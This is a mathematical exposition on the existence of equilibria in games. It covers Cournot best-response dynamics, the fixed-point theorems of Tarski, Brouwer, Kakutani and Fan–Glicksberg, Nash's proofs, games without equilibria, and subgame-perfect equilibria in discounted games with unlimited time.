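With four firms, a firm's best response is 12 minus the output of the other three, divided by 2. In equilibrium each firm therefore produces 12 minus total output, so all four produce the same amount, 12/5 = 2.4. But if they all start at 2.3, they go to 2.55, then 2.175, then 2.7375. Each firm now reacts to three others, so the distance from 2.4 grows by half at every step. Three firms are the borderline case. Their equilibrium output is 3 each, but if they all start at 2, they alternate between 2 and 4 forever.

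Economists know this result from a paper that R. D. Theocharis published in 1960. According to Puu's *On the stability of Cournot equilibrium when the number of competitors increases* (2008), Tord Palander had made the same argument two decades earlier. The result is awkward for economics because it suggests that a market becomes less stable as competition increases. Puu blames the assumption of constant unit costs, which allows every additional firm to be arbitrarily large. He avoids the instability by giving firms capacity limits that fall as the number of firms rises.

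The swings also can't keep growing, because firms can't produce negative amounts. *On the Oscillations in Cournot Games with Best Response Strategies* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) proves that when prices fall linearly with output, simultaneous best responses lead either to an equilibrium or to a cycle of two states. Four firms that each start by producing 0 alternate between 0 and 6.

If the firms adjust one at a time, however, they do converge to equilibrium. Starting from 0, the four firms choose 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.75 in the first round and about 3.38, 3.19, 2.34 and 1.55 in the second, and their outputs continue towards 2.4 each. Liu and colleagues explain that the Cournot game is a potential game. A single function of all the outputs rises by exactly as much as the profit of the firm that adjusts, so firms that take turns move towards its maximum.

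A game can have an equilibrium even if its best responses aren't a contraction. Banach's theorem never applies to the best responses of a game with several solutions, such as the concession game, because a contraction has only one fixed point.

### Best responses that rise together

Alfred Tarski's fixed-point theorem, published in its general form in 1955, applies to a map from a set to itself that preserves order, so that a higher input always gives an output at least as high. Every collection of points in the set must also have a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound in the set. The numbers from 0 to 1 satisfy this second condition, and so do lists of such numbers if one list counts as higher than another only when no entry is lower. Under these conditions, the map has a lowest fixed point and a highest one, which may coincide, even if the map isn't continuous.

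Every nondecreasing map f from the interval [0, 1] to itself has a greatest fixed point. To prove this, consider all points x with x ≤ f(x). There is at least one, since 0 ≤ f(0). Let u be their least upper bound. For each such x, we have x ≤ u, and therefore x ≤ f(x) ≤ f(u), because f is nondecreasing. So f(u) is also an upper bound, which means that u ≤ f(u). Applying f to both sides gives f(u) ≤ f(f(u)), so f(u) is one of these points and f(u) ≤ u. Hence f(u) = u. Every fixed point is one of these points, so none is greater than u.

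A map that preserves order can jump only upwards, so its graph can't go from above the line y = x to below it without touching the line. A map that jumps downwards can jump over the line, as the best response does at p = 1/2 in the version of Death in Damascus without a ratifiable policy.

Donald Topkis, Xavier Vives, and Paul Milgrom and John Roberts applied Tarski's theorem to games in which each player wants to do more when the others do more. A stag hunt is a typical example. Suppose five hunters each choose between stag and hare. Everyone who hunts stag gets 1 for each stag hunter, including themselves. A hare is worth 0.5 to Anna, 2.5 to Ben and to Clara, 4.5 to David and 5.5 to Emma. Hunting stag becomes more attractive as more people do it, so the best responses preserve order.

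| Step | Hunting stag, if everyone starts with stag | Hunting stag, if everyone starts with hare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anna, Ben, Clara, David, Emma | nobody |
| 1 | Anna, Ben, Clara, David | Anna |
| 2 | Anna, Ben, Clara | Anna |
| 3 | Anna, Ben, Clara | Anna |

If everyone starts with stag, Emma switches to hare first, because she gets only 5 even when all five hunt stag. David switches next, because he gets only 4 without Emma. The other three get 3 each and stay with stag. If everyone starts with hare, Anna switches to stag, because she gets 1 even when she hunts alone. Nobody joins her, because two stag hunters would get only 2 each.

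These are the highest and lowest solutions. In the only other solution, which lies between them, Anna hunts stag and Ben and Clara each do so half the time. Milgrom and Roberts showed in 1990 that the two extremes also limit what players can reasonably do. If the hunters repeatedly rule out choices that can't be best, they will conclude that Anna hunts stag and that David and Emma hunt hare, leaving only Ben's and Clara's choices open.

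The concession game also fits this pattern if we order policies separately for each agent. An agent should stay when the other concedes and concede when the other stays. Suppose "higher" means staying more for agent 1 and conceding more for agent 2. Then each agent's best response rises with the other's policy, and in the two extreme solutions one agent always stays and the other always concedes. The same reordering works for two Cournot firms. It fails for three, because each firm would have to be ordered in the opposite way to both of the others, and there are only two ways to order outputs.

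### A circle without these features

In matching pennies, two agents simultaneously show heads or tails. Agent 1 wins if the coins match, and agent 2 wins if they differ. Backward induction doesn't help even in the last round, because neither agent moves first. The agents can't read each other's programs. Their best responses jump from heads to tails, so they don't form a contraction. Agent 1 wants to copy agent 2, and agent 2 wants to do the opposite, so one best response rises and the other falls. Reversing the order of heads and tails for one agent only swaps which response rises and which falls.

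Let x be 1 if agent 1 shows heads and 0 if it shows tails. Agent 2's best response to x is 1 − x, and agent 1's best response to that is also 1 − x. A solution without randomization would therefore have to satisfy x = 1 − x, which neither 0 nor 1 does. If the agents may randomize, it is a solution for each to show heads with probability 1/2. Proving that every finite game has a solution when agents may randomize requires a topological theorem such as Brouwer's or Kakutani's, which relies on a form of continuity and on the shape of the set of candidates.

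## Existence of mutually best choices in a single round

In a single round there is no history to react to, so a policy is a list of probabilities, one for each action. Game theorists call such a list a mixed strategy, or a pure strategy if it gives one action probability 1.

In matching pennies, let the winner get 1 and the loser 0. Whichever sides the two agents show, the loser would have won by showing the other side, so none of the four pairs of pure strategies is a solution.

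Now let agent 1 show heads with probability x and agent 2 with probability y. Agent 1 wins with probability y if it shows heads and 1 − y if it shows tails. Its best response is therefore x = 1 if y is above 1/2, x = 0 if y is below 1/2, and any x if y is 1/2. Agent 2 wants the coins to differ, so its best response is y = 0 if x is above 1/2, y = 1 if x is below 1/2, and any y if x is 1/2.

We can draw both rules in a square, with x running from left to right and y from bottom to top. Agent 1's best responses form a path that runs up the left edge to half its height, crosses horizontally to the right edge, and runs up that edge to the top. Agent 2's path starts in the top left corner, follows the top edge to its middle, goes straight down to the bottom edge, and follows it to the bottom right corner. The paths meet only at the centre, so the only solution is (1/2, 1/2), where each agent wins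 half the time.

The paths cross where both agents are indifferent. If agent 1 always showed heads when indifferent, its path would have a gap in the middle, and agent 2's path would pass through that gap. A general proof therefore has to include all best responses in each situation, not just one.

### The theorems of Brouwer and Kakutani

By L. E. J. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, from 1911, if a nonempty set in a finite-dimensional space is compact and convex, every continuous map from the set to itself has a fixed point. A set in such a space is compact if it is bounded, meaning it fits inside some ball, and closed, meaning it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its points. A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. A map is continuous if a small enough change in the input changes the output as little as we like.

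For the interval from 0 to 1 the proof is short. The output at 0 can't be below 0, and the output at 1 can't be above 1. The graph of the map therefore starts on or above the line y = x and ends on or below it, and a graph without jumps must touch the line somewhere. In higher dimensions the theorem is much harder to prove. None of its conditions is superfluous:

| Missing condition | Set | Map | Why there is no fixed point |
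|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded | all real numbers | x goes to x + 1 | every point moves to the right |
| Closed | numbers from 0 up to, but not including, 1 | x goes to (x + 1)/2 | only 1 would stay in place, and it is not in the set |
| Convex | a circle without its interior | a quarter turn | only the centre would stay in place, and it is not in the set |
| Continuous | numbers from 0 to 1 | x goes to 1 if x is below 1/2, and to 0 otherwise | the graph jumps over the line y = x |

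In 1941 Shizuo Kakutani extended the theorem to set-valued maps. The set of inputs must again be nonempty, compact and convex, and each input must have a nonempty, convex set of outputs within the same set. The map must have a closed graph instead of being continuous. This means that if a sequence of inputs converges to x, and a sequence made of one output from each input converges to y, then y must be an output of x. Under these conditions, some input belongs to its own output set.

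The map in the last row of the table illustrates the two new conditions. It is also the best-response map in the version of Death in Damascus that has no ratifiable policy. Its graph isn't closed, because inputs just below 1/2 have the output 1, but 1/2 has only the output 0. If we give 1/2 both outputs, 0 and 1, the graph is closed, but the output set at 1/2 isn't convex and there is still no fixed point. If we give 1/2 every output from 0 to 1, both conditions hold, and 1/2 is a fixed point.

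In one dimension, we can prove Kakutani's theorem by repeatedly halving an interval. We start with the interval from 0 to 1. Its left end has an output at or to the right of itself, and its right end has an output at or to the left of itself. We then take any output of the midpoint. If this output is at or to the right of the midpoint, the midpoint becomes the new left end. Otherwise, it becomes the new right end. The new interval is half as long, and its ends have the same property.

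If we continue, the ends close in on a single point x. A subsequence of the left ends' outputs converges to a limit p that is at least x, and a subsequence of the right ends' outputs converges to a limit q that is at most x. Both p and q are outputs of x because the graph is closed. Since x lies between them and its output set is convex, x is one of its own outputs.

### Nash's proof through Kakutani's theorem

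In his 1950 paper, Nash proved that every game with finitely many players, each with finitely many actions, has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. The proof takes only a few lines, and he thanks David Gale for suggesting that Kakutani's theorem would simplify it. Nash applies the theorem to the map that takes each profile to the set of all profiles that counter it, meaning those that consist of best responses to it. We have to check that this map satisfies Kakutani's conditions.

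A mixed strategy for a player with m actions is a list of m numbers that are at least 0 and sum to 1. The set of these lists is called a simplex. It is a line segment for two actions, a triangle for three, and a tetrahedron for four. A profile consists of one point from each player's simplex, so the set of all profiles is the product of the simplices. In matching pennies, this set is a square, the product of two segments.

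This set is bounded because no probability exceeds 1. It is closed because a limit of lists of nonnegative numbers that sum to 1 is another such list. It is convex because an average of two mixed strategies is a mixed strategy.

Fix the strategies of the other players and let u(a) be a player's expected payoff from action a. If the player chooses each action a with probability p(a), its expected payoff is the sum of p(a) × u(a) over all its actions. This is a weighted average of the numbers u(a), so no mixed strategy can do better than the best action. The player has finitely many actions, so at least one is best, and the set of best responses isn't empty.

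The best responses are exactly the mixed strategies that use only best actions. If two strategies earn the highest payoff, any weighted average of them does too, because the expected payoff is linear in the player's own probabilities. So each player's set of best responses is convex, and therefore so is the set of profiles that counter a given profile.

To show that the graph is closed, suppose that the profiles P₁, P₂, … converge to P, that Q₁, Q₂, … converge to Q, and that each Qₖ counters Pₖ. Fix any player and any alternative strategy r for that player. The player's strategy in Qₖ earns at least as much as r against the other players' strategies in Pₖ. Expected payoffs are continuous because they are sums of products of probabilities and fixed numbers, so both sides of this inequality converge to the corresponding payoffs for P and Q as k grows. The player's strategy in Q therefore earns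 at least as much as r against the others' strategies in P. This is true for every player and every r, so Q counters P.

Kakutani's theorem now gives a profile that counters itself, which is an equilibrium.

Linearity also explains why best responses jump. In matching pennies, agent 1's payoff is a straight line as a function of x. The line slopes down if y is below 1/2 and up if y is above, so the best x jumps from 0 to 1 as y rises past 1/2. At y = 1/2 the line is flat, and every x is a best response. Randomization therefore helps by turning the four separate pairs of pure strategies into a full square and by filling the gap at each jump with a convex set of best responses.

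Nash notes that for two players with opposite interests, the existence of an equilibrium is equivalent to John von Neumann's minimax theorem. According to that theorem, every finite game of this kind has a value v such that one player can guarantee itself an average payoff of at least v, and the other can hold that payoff to at most v.

### Nash's proof through Brouwer's theorem

A year later, Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, gave a proof that needs only Brouwer's theorem and that he considered a considerable improvement. Best responses jump, so he replaced them with a map that adjusts each strategy gradually. For each action, the map compares what the player would get from that action with what its current mixed strategy gets. If the action is better, the difference is the action's gain. Otherwise, the gain is 0. If G is the sum of the player's gains, then

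new probability of an action = (old probability + gain of the action)/(1 + G).

The new probabilities are never negative, and they sum to (1 + G)/(1 + G) = 1, so they form a mixed strategy. For example, suppose two agents play matching pennies and agent 1 wants the coins to match. Agent 1 shows heads with probability 0.8, and agent 2 shows heads with probability 0.3.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
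| Old probability of heads | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Current expected payoff | 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38 | 1 − 0.38 = 0.62 |
| Payoff from heads | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Payoff from tails | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Gain of heads | 0 | 0 |
| Gain of tails | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| New probability of heads | 0.8/1.32 ≈ 0.606 | 0.3/1.18 ≈ 0.254 |

Both agents shift towards tails, which is the better action for each of them against the other's old strategy.

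The map is continuous because payoffs are continuous, replacing negative differences with 0 creates no jump, and the denominator is never less than 1, so it has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem. The remaining step is to show that its fixed points are exactly the equilibria.

In an equilibrium, no action does better than the player's current strategy, so all gains are 0 and the map changes nothing. Conversely, suppose the map leaves a profile unchanged. A player's expected payoff is an average over the actions it uses, so at least one of them does no better than the average and has a gain of 0. The map divides the probability of this action by 1 + G, which leaves it unchanged only if G = 0. So none of the player's actions has a positive gain. A mixed strategy can't do better than the best single action, so the player is playing a best response. The same argument applies to every player,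 so the profile is an equilibrium.

The proof doesn't show how to find an equilibrium. In the example, agent 1's probability moved closer to 1/2, but agent 2's moved further away. If the agents start close to (1/2, 1/2) but not at it, applying the map repeatedly moves them further away.

Nash also used the map to prove that every symmetric finite game has a symmetric equilibrium. The map applies the same rule to players in the same position, so it takes symmetric profiles to symmetric profiles. These profiles form a compact, convex set, so by Brouwer's theorem the map has a fixed point among them. Therefore, if two agents must run the same policy in such a game, at least one policy is a best response to itself, provided they may randomize.

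### Games without a solution

Nash's theorem covers only finite games, and it assumes that players want to maximize expected payoffs. If we drop these assumptions, there may be no equilibrium.

Suppose each of two agents names a whole number. The larger number wins 1, the smaller gets 0, and a tie gives each agent 1/2. There is no equilibrium in pure strategies, because an agent that doesn't win can always name a larger number. There is no equilibrium in mixed strategies either. The probabilities in any mixed strategy sum to 1, so the opponent exceeds some number N less than one percent of the time. An agent that names N + 1 then wins more than 99 percent of the time, and the same argument works for any percentage below 100. In equilibrium, both agents would therefore have to win with certainty, which is impossible.

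This game doesn't even have an approximate solution. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain more than ε by changing its strategy. But in this game one of the agents always gets 1/2 or less and could get almost 1, so no pair of strategies is an ε-Nash equilibrium if ε is less than 1/2. Kakutani's theorem doesn't apply because the set of mixed strategies isn't compact. For example, the strategies of naming 1, naming 2, naming 3, and so on don't converge to any mixed strategy.

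A bounded set of choices doesn't guarantee that mutually best choices exist either. In 1957 Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe published a game in which two players choose numbers x and y between 0 and 1. The player who chooses x wins 1 from the other if y is less than x or greater than x + 1/2, and loses 1 if y is strictly between x and x + 1/2. If y equals x or x + 1/2, neither player wins. The game is a version of Colonel Blotto, in which two commanders divide their forces between battlefields. Here there are two battlefields, and one commander has a head start.

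*Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game* (Aspect and Ewerhart, 2026) restates the best that each player can guarantee. The most the x-player can guarantee is an average payoff of 1/3, by choosing 0, 1/2 and 1 with equal probability. The lowest average payoff the y-player can hold the x-player to is 3/7, by choosing 1/4, 1/2 and 1 with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. In equilibrium, the x-player would have to get at least 3/7, since some reply to any strategy of the y-player earns that much or comes arbitrarily close. By the corresponding argument for the y-player, the x-player would have to get at most 1/3. These two bounds are 2/21 apart, so there is no equilibrium, and no ε-Nash equilibrium for ε below 1/21.

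Real choices are always finite (prices come in whole cents, for example), so Nash's theorem applies to them, but the solution may then depend on details that seem irrelevant. Aspect and Ewerhart let both players choose only from evenly spaced points between 0 and 1. If 1/2 is one of the points, the game has the value 2/5 however fine the grid is, and the x-player chooses 0 with probability 1/5, the last point before 1/2 with probability 1/5, and 1 with probability 3/5. In the original game there is no last number before 1/2. If the x-player chooses 1/2 instead, the y-player can hold the x-player's expected payoff to 1/5 by choosing 1. When 1/2 isn't on the grid, the value is 1/3, 2/5, 3/7 or 1/2, depending on how we adapt the rule for draws, and 1/2 isn't between the two limits for the infinite game.

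Even a finite game may have no equilibrium if a player dislikes randomizing. Suppose agent 1 in matching pennies subtracts 0.4x(1 − x) from its payoff, a penalty that is 0 for a pure strategy and 0.1 for an even mixture. If y = 1/2, heads and tails are each worth 1/2 to agent 1, and an even mixture is worth only 0.4. Its only best responses are therefore x = 0 and x = 1, so the set of best responses isn't convex. For any other y, its only best response is also pure. But if agent 1 always uses a pure strategy, agent 2's best response is pure too, and we already know that none of the four pairs of pure strategies is an equilibrium.

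*Equilibrium without Independence* (Crawford, 1990) traces such failures to violations of the independence axiom of expected utility theory. According to this axiom, a person who prefers lottery A to lottery B also prefers a 30 percent chance of A to a 30 percent chance of B, if the remaining 70 percent brings the same lottery C in both cases. Together with the other standard axioms, it makes preferences linear in probabilities, as Nash's proof requires. Without the axiom, a person may strictly prefer each of two equally good lotteries to a random choice between them.

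There is also experimental evidence of the problem. In an experiment by Coombs and Huang that Crawford reviews, 45 percent of the observations were inconsistent with linear preferences. Of these, 59 percent were consistent with a taste for mixing and 41 percent with a distaste for it. Only the distaste threatens the existence of mutually best choices, because people with a taste for mixing still have convex sets of best responses.

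### Weaker conditions that still suffice

Glicksberg (1952), in *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem*, proved that games with infinitely many actions have an equilibrium in mixed strategies if the set of actions is compact and payoffs are continuous. He needed a version of Kakutani's theorem for infinite-dimensional spaces because a mixed strategy in these games is a probability distribution over infinitely many actions.

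For example, suppose agents 1 and 2 choose points x and y between 0 and 1. Agent 1 gets 1 − |x − y|, so it wants to be close to agent 2, while agent 2 gets |x − y|, so it wants to be far away. There is no equilibrium in pure strategies, because agent 1 would choose the same point as agent 2, which would then move away. It is an equilibrium, however, for agent 1 to choose 1/2 and agent 2 to choose 0 or 1 with equal probability. Agent 1 can't gain by moving, because the average distance is 1/2 wherever it goes, and agent 2 can't gain because no point is further than 1/2 from the middle.

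In 1965 J. B. Rosen proved that randomization is unnecessary if each player's payoff is continuous, and concave in that player's own choice, and the set of possible choices is compact and convex. A payoff is concave if a choice halfway between two others is always worth at least the average of the two, and similarly for other proportions. If two choices are both best, every choice between them is then also best, so the best responses form a convex set without randomization. In the game of distances, agent 2's payoff is not concave, because when agent 1 is in the middle, the point halfway between 0 and 1 is worse for agent 2 than either end.

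Cournot competition satisfies Rosen's conditions if we cap each firm's output at 12. A firm's profit is x(12 − x − q), where x is its own output and q is now the combined output of all the other firms, and this profit is concave in x. Four firms therefore have mutually best outputs, even though their best responses don't form a contraction.

Rosen also gave a condition for uniqueness. Take any two different profiles, multiply the change in each player's choice by the change in its marginal payoff, and add up the products. If the sum is always negative, there is only one equilibrium. In the Cournot model, a firm's marginal profit is 12 minus total output minus its own output. If outputs change by d₁, d₂, … and total output changes by D, the sum is

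−D² − (d₁² + d₂² + …),

which is always negative. The equilibrium is therefore unique for any number of firms.

Many economic games have discontinuous payoffs. Reny (2020), in *Nash Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games*, lists price competition, auctions and elections, where a tiny change in a price, a bid or a policy position can turn a loser into a winner. Suppose two firms with no costs compete for one customer, who buys at the lower price if it is at most 10 and chooses at random if the prices are equal. If both firms charge 6, each earns 3 on average. If one firm lowers its price to 5.99, it earns 5.99 and the other earns nothing.

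In 1986 Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin proved existence theorems that allow such jumps. One of their conditions is that the players' *total* payoff never drops suddenly when a sequence of profiles reaches its limit. Price competition satisfies this condition because when a customer switches between firms at a common price, one firm gains exactly what the other loses. The condition isn't sufficient on its own, since the Sion–Wolfe game satisfies it, with a total payoff that is always 0, but has no equilibrium.

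Reny's own theorem, from 1999, uses two conditions that are often easy to check. The first is that the game is payoff secure, which means that each player always has a choice that guarantees it almost its current payoff even if the others change their choices slightly. For example, a firm that charges 6 and earns 3 could earn nothing if its rival charges slightly less, but by charging 5.9 it guarantees itself 5.9 as long as the rival's price stays close to 6. The second condition, which Leo Simon introduced in 1987, is that whenever one player's payoff drops suddenly in the limit, another player's payoff rises suddenly. A game that meets both conditions has an equilibrium in pure strategies if the sets of choices are compact and convex, payoffs are bounded, and each player's payoff has no dips between two better choices of its own. In the example, the equilibrium is for both firms to charge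 0.

According to Reny, nearly all recent proofs in this area work by contradiction. If there were no equilibrium, then at every profile some player would have a strictly better reply. These proofs combine the better replies into a set-valued map and show that the map has a fixed point. At that fixed point, some player's choice would have to be strictly better than itself, which is impossible.

We can apply the theorem to mixed strategies by treating each mixed strategy as a single choice. The Sion–Wolfe game has no equilibrium in mixed strategies, so it must violate one of the theorem's conditions. Its payoffs always sum to zero, so one player's sudden loss is always the other's sudden gain, and security is the only condition it can violate. Some common games satisfy security but not Simon's condition. Reny's example is a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder pays its own bid and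 no bidder knows how much the object is worth to the others.

### The objection from indifference

In matching pennies, as in the concession game, an indifferent agent has no reason of its own to randomize in the proportions the equilibrium requires. The problem looks worse when the probabilities are more complicated. In *Non-Cooperative Games*, Nash solves a simplified three-player poker game with only one equilibrium, in which the first player opens the betting on a high card with probability (21 − √321)/10, or about 0.308. Given what the others do, this player would do just as well by always or never opening on a high card.

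The objection doesn't affect the existence theorems, but it does cast doubt on equilibrium as a prediction or as advice.

In matching pennies, an agent that shows heads with probability 1/2 wins half the time even if its opponent knows its strategy, while an agent that always shows heads can lose every time. Von Neumann's theorem implies that a player in any finite two-person game with opposite interests can protect itself in this way. Randomizing as the equilibrium requires doesn't give this protection in every game, though. In the concession game, an agent that concedes with probability 1/4 has an expected value of 0 in equilibrium, but about −2.3 against an opponent that never concedes. It could guarantee 0 by conceding at once.

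John Harsanyi proposed another answer in 1973. He assumed that each player's payoffs vary slightly for reasons that only that player knows, such as its mood. Suppose that in matching pennies each agent gets a small bonus for showing heads, and that the two bonuses are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.1. Each agent knows only its own bonus. Agent 1 then strictly prefers heads if its bonus is above 1 − 2y, and tails if it is below. Agent 2 strictly prefers heads if its bonus is above 2x − 1. The two probabilities of heads therefore satisfy

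x = 1 − (1 − 2y)/0.1 and y = 1 − (2x − 1)/0.1,

which gives x ≈ 0.526 and y ≈ 0.476.

Neither agent randomizes. Agent 1 shows heads whenever its bonus is above about 0.047, and agent 2 whenever its bonus is above about 0.052. But since neither can see the other's bonus, each faces an opponent that seems to randomize almost evenly. If the bonuses are at most 0.01, the probabilities of heads are about 0.5025 and 0.4975, and they approach 1/2 as the bonuses shrink. Harsanyi proved that the equilibria of almost all finite games can arise in this way, and that the exact distribution of the payoff disturbances doesn't matter in the limit. His argument, known as purification, requires the disturbances to exist and remain private, so it doesn't help explain the behaviour of two programs whose payoffs are exact and known to both.

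We could also interpret the probabilities as beliefs. Agent 1 then simply shows heads or tails, and the 1/2 describes agent 2's uncertainty about which. Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger showed in 1995 that two players' beliefs form an equilibrium if each player knows the other's payoffs, knows that the other is rational, and knows what the other believes about its choice.

To prove this, suppose agent 2 thinks that agent 1 might show heads. Agent 2 knows what agent 1 believes and knows that agent 1 will choose a best response to that belief, so heads must be a best response. The same is true of every other action that agent 2 considers possible. Agent 2's belief, read as a mixed strategy for agent 1, therefore includes only best responses to agent 1's belief. The same argument works with the agents reversed, so the two beliefs form a Nash equilibrium. With three or more agents, stronger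 assumptions are necessary, partly because two agents might disagree about what a third will do.

Crawford uses the same idea to restore existence for players who dislike randomizing. In his "equilibrium in beliefs", a player can be certain of its own choice while the other players are uncertain about it. Such an equilibrium exists even if no Nash equilibrium does. In the example with the penalty, agent 1 can show heads for certain, as long as agent 2 thinks agent 1 is equally likely to show heads or tails.

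This interpretation removes the need to randomize, but it doesn't explain why the agents should hold these beliefs or know each other's. Under it, the existence theorems establish that an equilibrium in beliefs exists, not that the agents' actual policies are mutually optimal. If agent 1 always shows heads but agent 2 considers it unpredictable, their beliefs are in equilibrium, yet agent 2 would do better if it knew agent 1's policy.

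## Existence of mutually optimal policies over unlimited time

When a game has no last round, a policy fixes a choice after each of infinitely many histories, so an agent has infinitely many deterministic policies and Nash's theorem doesn't cover this case. Mutually optimal policies still exist if there are finitely many agents, actions and percepts, rewards are bounded and discounted, and all agents share one history because monitoring is perfect and no percepts are private. The game must also specify percept probabilities after every history, including those that never occur.

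The concession game has more solutions once policies can vary from round to round. Suppose that in odd rounds agent 1 concedes with probability 19/36 and agent 2 stays for certain, while in even rounds they swap roles. At the start of each round, the game is worth 0 to the agent that may concede and 10/9 to the other, as we can check by comparing the two actions:

| | Agent that may concede this round | Other agent |
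|---|---|---|
| Value of conceding | 0 | 0 |
| Value of staying | −1 + 0.9 × 10/9 = 0 | 19/36 × 3 + 17/36 × (−1 + 0.9 × 0) = 10/9 |

The agent that may concede is indifferent, and the other should stay. But the table compares actions in only one round, and an agent could also change its choices in many rounds. The existence proof has to deal with the same difficulty.

### Compactness and continuity

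There are finitely many histories of each length, so we can number all histories h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on. A profile assigns a mixed strategy to every agent at every history. The set of profiles is therefore a product of countably many simplices. It is convex because averaging two profiles history by history gives another profile.

A sequence of profiles converges if its probabilities converge at each history, even if they converge more slowly at some histories than at others. For example, the policies "stay for n rounds, then concede" converge to "always stay" as n grows, because the probability of conceding in any given round is 0 once n is large enough.

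Tychonoff's theorem implies that any product of compact sets is compact under this kind of convergence. For countably many sets, we can prove this directly. Given any sequence of profiles, we choose a subsequence that converges at h₁, then a subsequence of that one that converges at h₂, and so on. We then take the first profile of the first subsequence, the second profile of the second, and so on. The resulting sequence converges at every history.

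Discounting makes values continuous. With γ = 0.9, rewards 44 or more rounds away carry less than one percent of the total weight, so two profiles that agree for 44 rounds have almost the same value. If they only nearly agree, their values are still close, because the expected rewards in those rounds are sums of products of finitely many probabilities. Including more rounds gives more precision, since less than a hundredth of a percent of the weight remains after 88 rounds.

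Against an opponent that never concedes, staying for n rounds and then conceding is worth −10(1 − 0.9ⁿ). As n grows, this approaches −10, the value of always staying. If agents instead cared about their average reward over unlimited time, every policy that eventually concedes would be worth 0 and always staying would be worth −1, so the value would jump from 0 to −1 in the limit.

### Best responses at each history

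We cannot copy Nash's proof by mapping each profile to all profiles of best responses, with values measured at the start of the game, because the sets of best responses may not be convex.

Suppose agent 2 follows the alternating policy above, staying in odd rounds and conceding with probability 19/36 in even rounds. Agent 1 can concede in every round, which is worth 0. It can also stay for two rounds and concede from the third round on. This costs 1 in the first round and brings an expected 10/9 in the second, so it is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10/9 = 0. Both policies are optimal from the start. If we average them history by history, agent 1 concedes with probability 1/2 in each of the first two rounds, and its value is

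1/2 × (−1 + 0.9 × 1/2 × 10/9) = −1/4.

Conceding in the second round is a mistake, but it costs nothing under a policy that never reaches that round. The averaged policy does reach it. (Tossing one coin at the start to choose between the two whole policies would still be worth 0.)

We therefore choose best responses separately at each history. Given a profile σ, we treat each history as a single-round game in which each agent receives that round's reward plus γ times the value of σ to that agent after the resulting history. Let B(σ) be the set of profiles in which every agent, at every history, plays a best response in that history's single-round game to what σ prescribes for the others.

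The later values are fixed numbers in each of these games, so each agent's payoff is linear in its own probabilities. By the argument in Nash's proof, the best responses at each history form a nonempty convex set, and the product of these sets over all histories is also nonempty and convex. The graph of B is closed because each best-response condition is an inequality between continuous payoffs at one history, and such inequalities are preserved in the limit.

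For example, if both agents in the concession game concede with probability 1/2 in every round, the game is worth about 0.65 to each. Staying is then worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−1 + 0.9 × 0.65) ≈ 1.29, so B prescribes that both stay in every round. If both always stay, the game is worth −10 to each and staying is worth −1 + 0.9 × (−10) = −10, so B prescribes that both concede. The calculation in the table shows that the alternating profile belongs to its own output set.

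### The infinite-dimensional fixed-point theorem

Kakutani's theorem applies only in finitely many dimensions, where every closed and bounded set is compact. In infinitely many dimensions, a closed and bounded set may not be compact, and even a continuous map from a closed, bounded and convex set to itself may have no fixed point.

One map with no fixed point takes any infinite list of numbers x₁, x₂, … whose squares have a sum S of at most 1, shifts every number one place to the right, and puts √(1 − S) in the first place. The squares in the output always sum to 1, so a fixed point would need S = 1. Its first number would then be √(1 − 1) = 0, and each later number would equal the one before it, so all the numbers would be 0 and S would be 0, which contradicts S = 1.

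With the usual distance between lists, this map is continuous, but the set isn't compact because the lists with a 1 in one place and 0 everywhere else are all √2 apart. If we only require convergence in each place separately, the set becomes compact, but the map is no longer continuous. As the 1 moves further along, these lists and their outputs both converge to the list of zeros, yet the output for the list of zeros has a 1 in the first place.

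Policies avoid this conflict because discounting makes values continuous even when policies converge only at each history separately. We can therefore use a theorem that Ky Fan and Irving Glicksberg each published in 1952, which extends Kakutani's theorem to compact convex sets in *locally convex* spaces, where every point has arbitrarily small convex neighbourhoods. The space of infinite lists with convergence in each place is locally convex, because restricting finitely many entries to small intervals gives a convex neighbourhood. The other conditions are the same as Kakutani's, and B satisfies them, so some profile σ belongs to B(σ).

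### From one round to the whole policy

At this fixed point, no agent can gain by changing its choice at one history and then returning to its policy. The one-shot deviation principle therefore implies that no agent can gain by any other change of policy.

To prove this, suppose that some other policy gains an amount d after some history. The distant future has little weight, so the agent still gains at least d/2 if it follows the other policy for a large enough number n of rounds and then returns to its original one. In the last of these n rounds, the agent is deviating for only a single round, which gains nothing, so it loses nothing by returning one round earlier. Repeating this argument removes all the deviations, from last to first. The agent is then following its original policy and still gaining at least d/2, which is impossible.

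Sorin gives a direct version of the argument in *Discounted Stochastic Games*. He writes the one-round inequality for every round, multiplies each by its discount weight and adds them up. The intermediate values cancel, leaving a comparison between the two whole policies.

The policies at the fixed point are therefore optimal after every history, which proves that mutually optimal policies that are subgame perfect exist. The principle also shows that the alternating policies are mutually optimal, since neither agent can gain by deviating in a single round.

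Without discounting, the principle can fail. Suppose an agent gets 1 if it works in every round and 0 otherwise. If its policy is never to work, it gains nothing by working in just one round, but always working would earn it 1.

### Limits of finite games

Another proof doesn't need an infinite-dimensional fixed-point theorem. We cut the game off after n rounds by setting all later rewards to 0. Backward induction then gives a subgame perfect equilibrium σₙ of the shortened game, because Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium in each single round.

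Some subsequence of σ₁, σ₂, … converges to a profile σ, because the space of profiles is compact. If an agent could gain d > 0 by leaving σ after some history, then by continuity it could gain at least d/2 by leaving σₙ in the shortened game, for large n in the subsequence. This contradicts the fact that σₙ is an equilibrium of the shortened game, so σ is an equilibrium of the unlimited game.

The whole sequence may not converge. In the turn-taking version of the concession game, the solutions for games with an odd number of turns converge to the one in which agent 1 concedes, and those for games with an even number converge to the one in which agent 2 concedes.

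Some solutions of an unlimited game are not limits of this kind. The concession game with simultaneous moves and n rounds has 2n + 1 solutions, and in all of them the agents' values at the start are (0, 0), (3, 0) or (0, 3). Any limit must therefore have one of these three pairs of values, but the alternating solution of the unlimited game has the values (0, 10/9).

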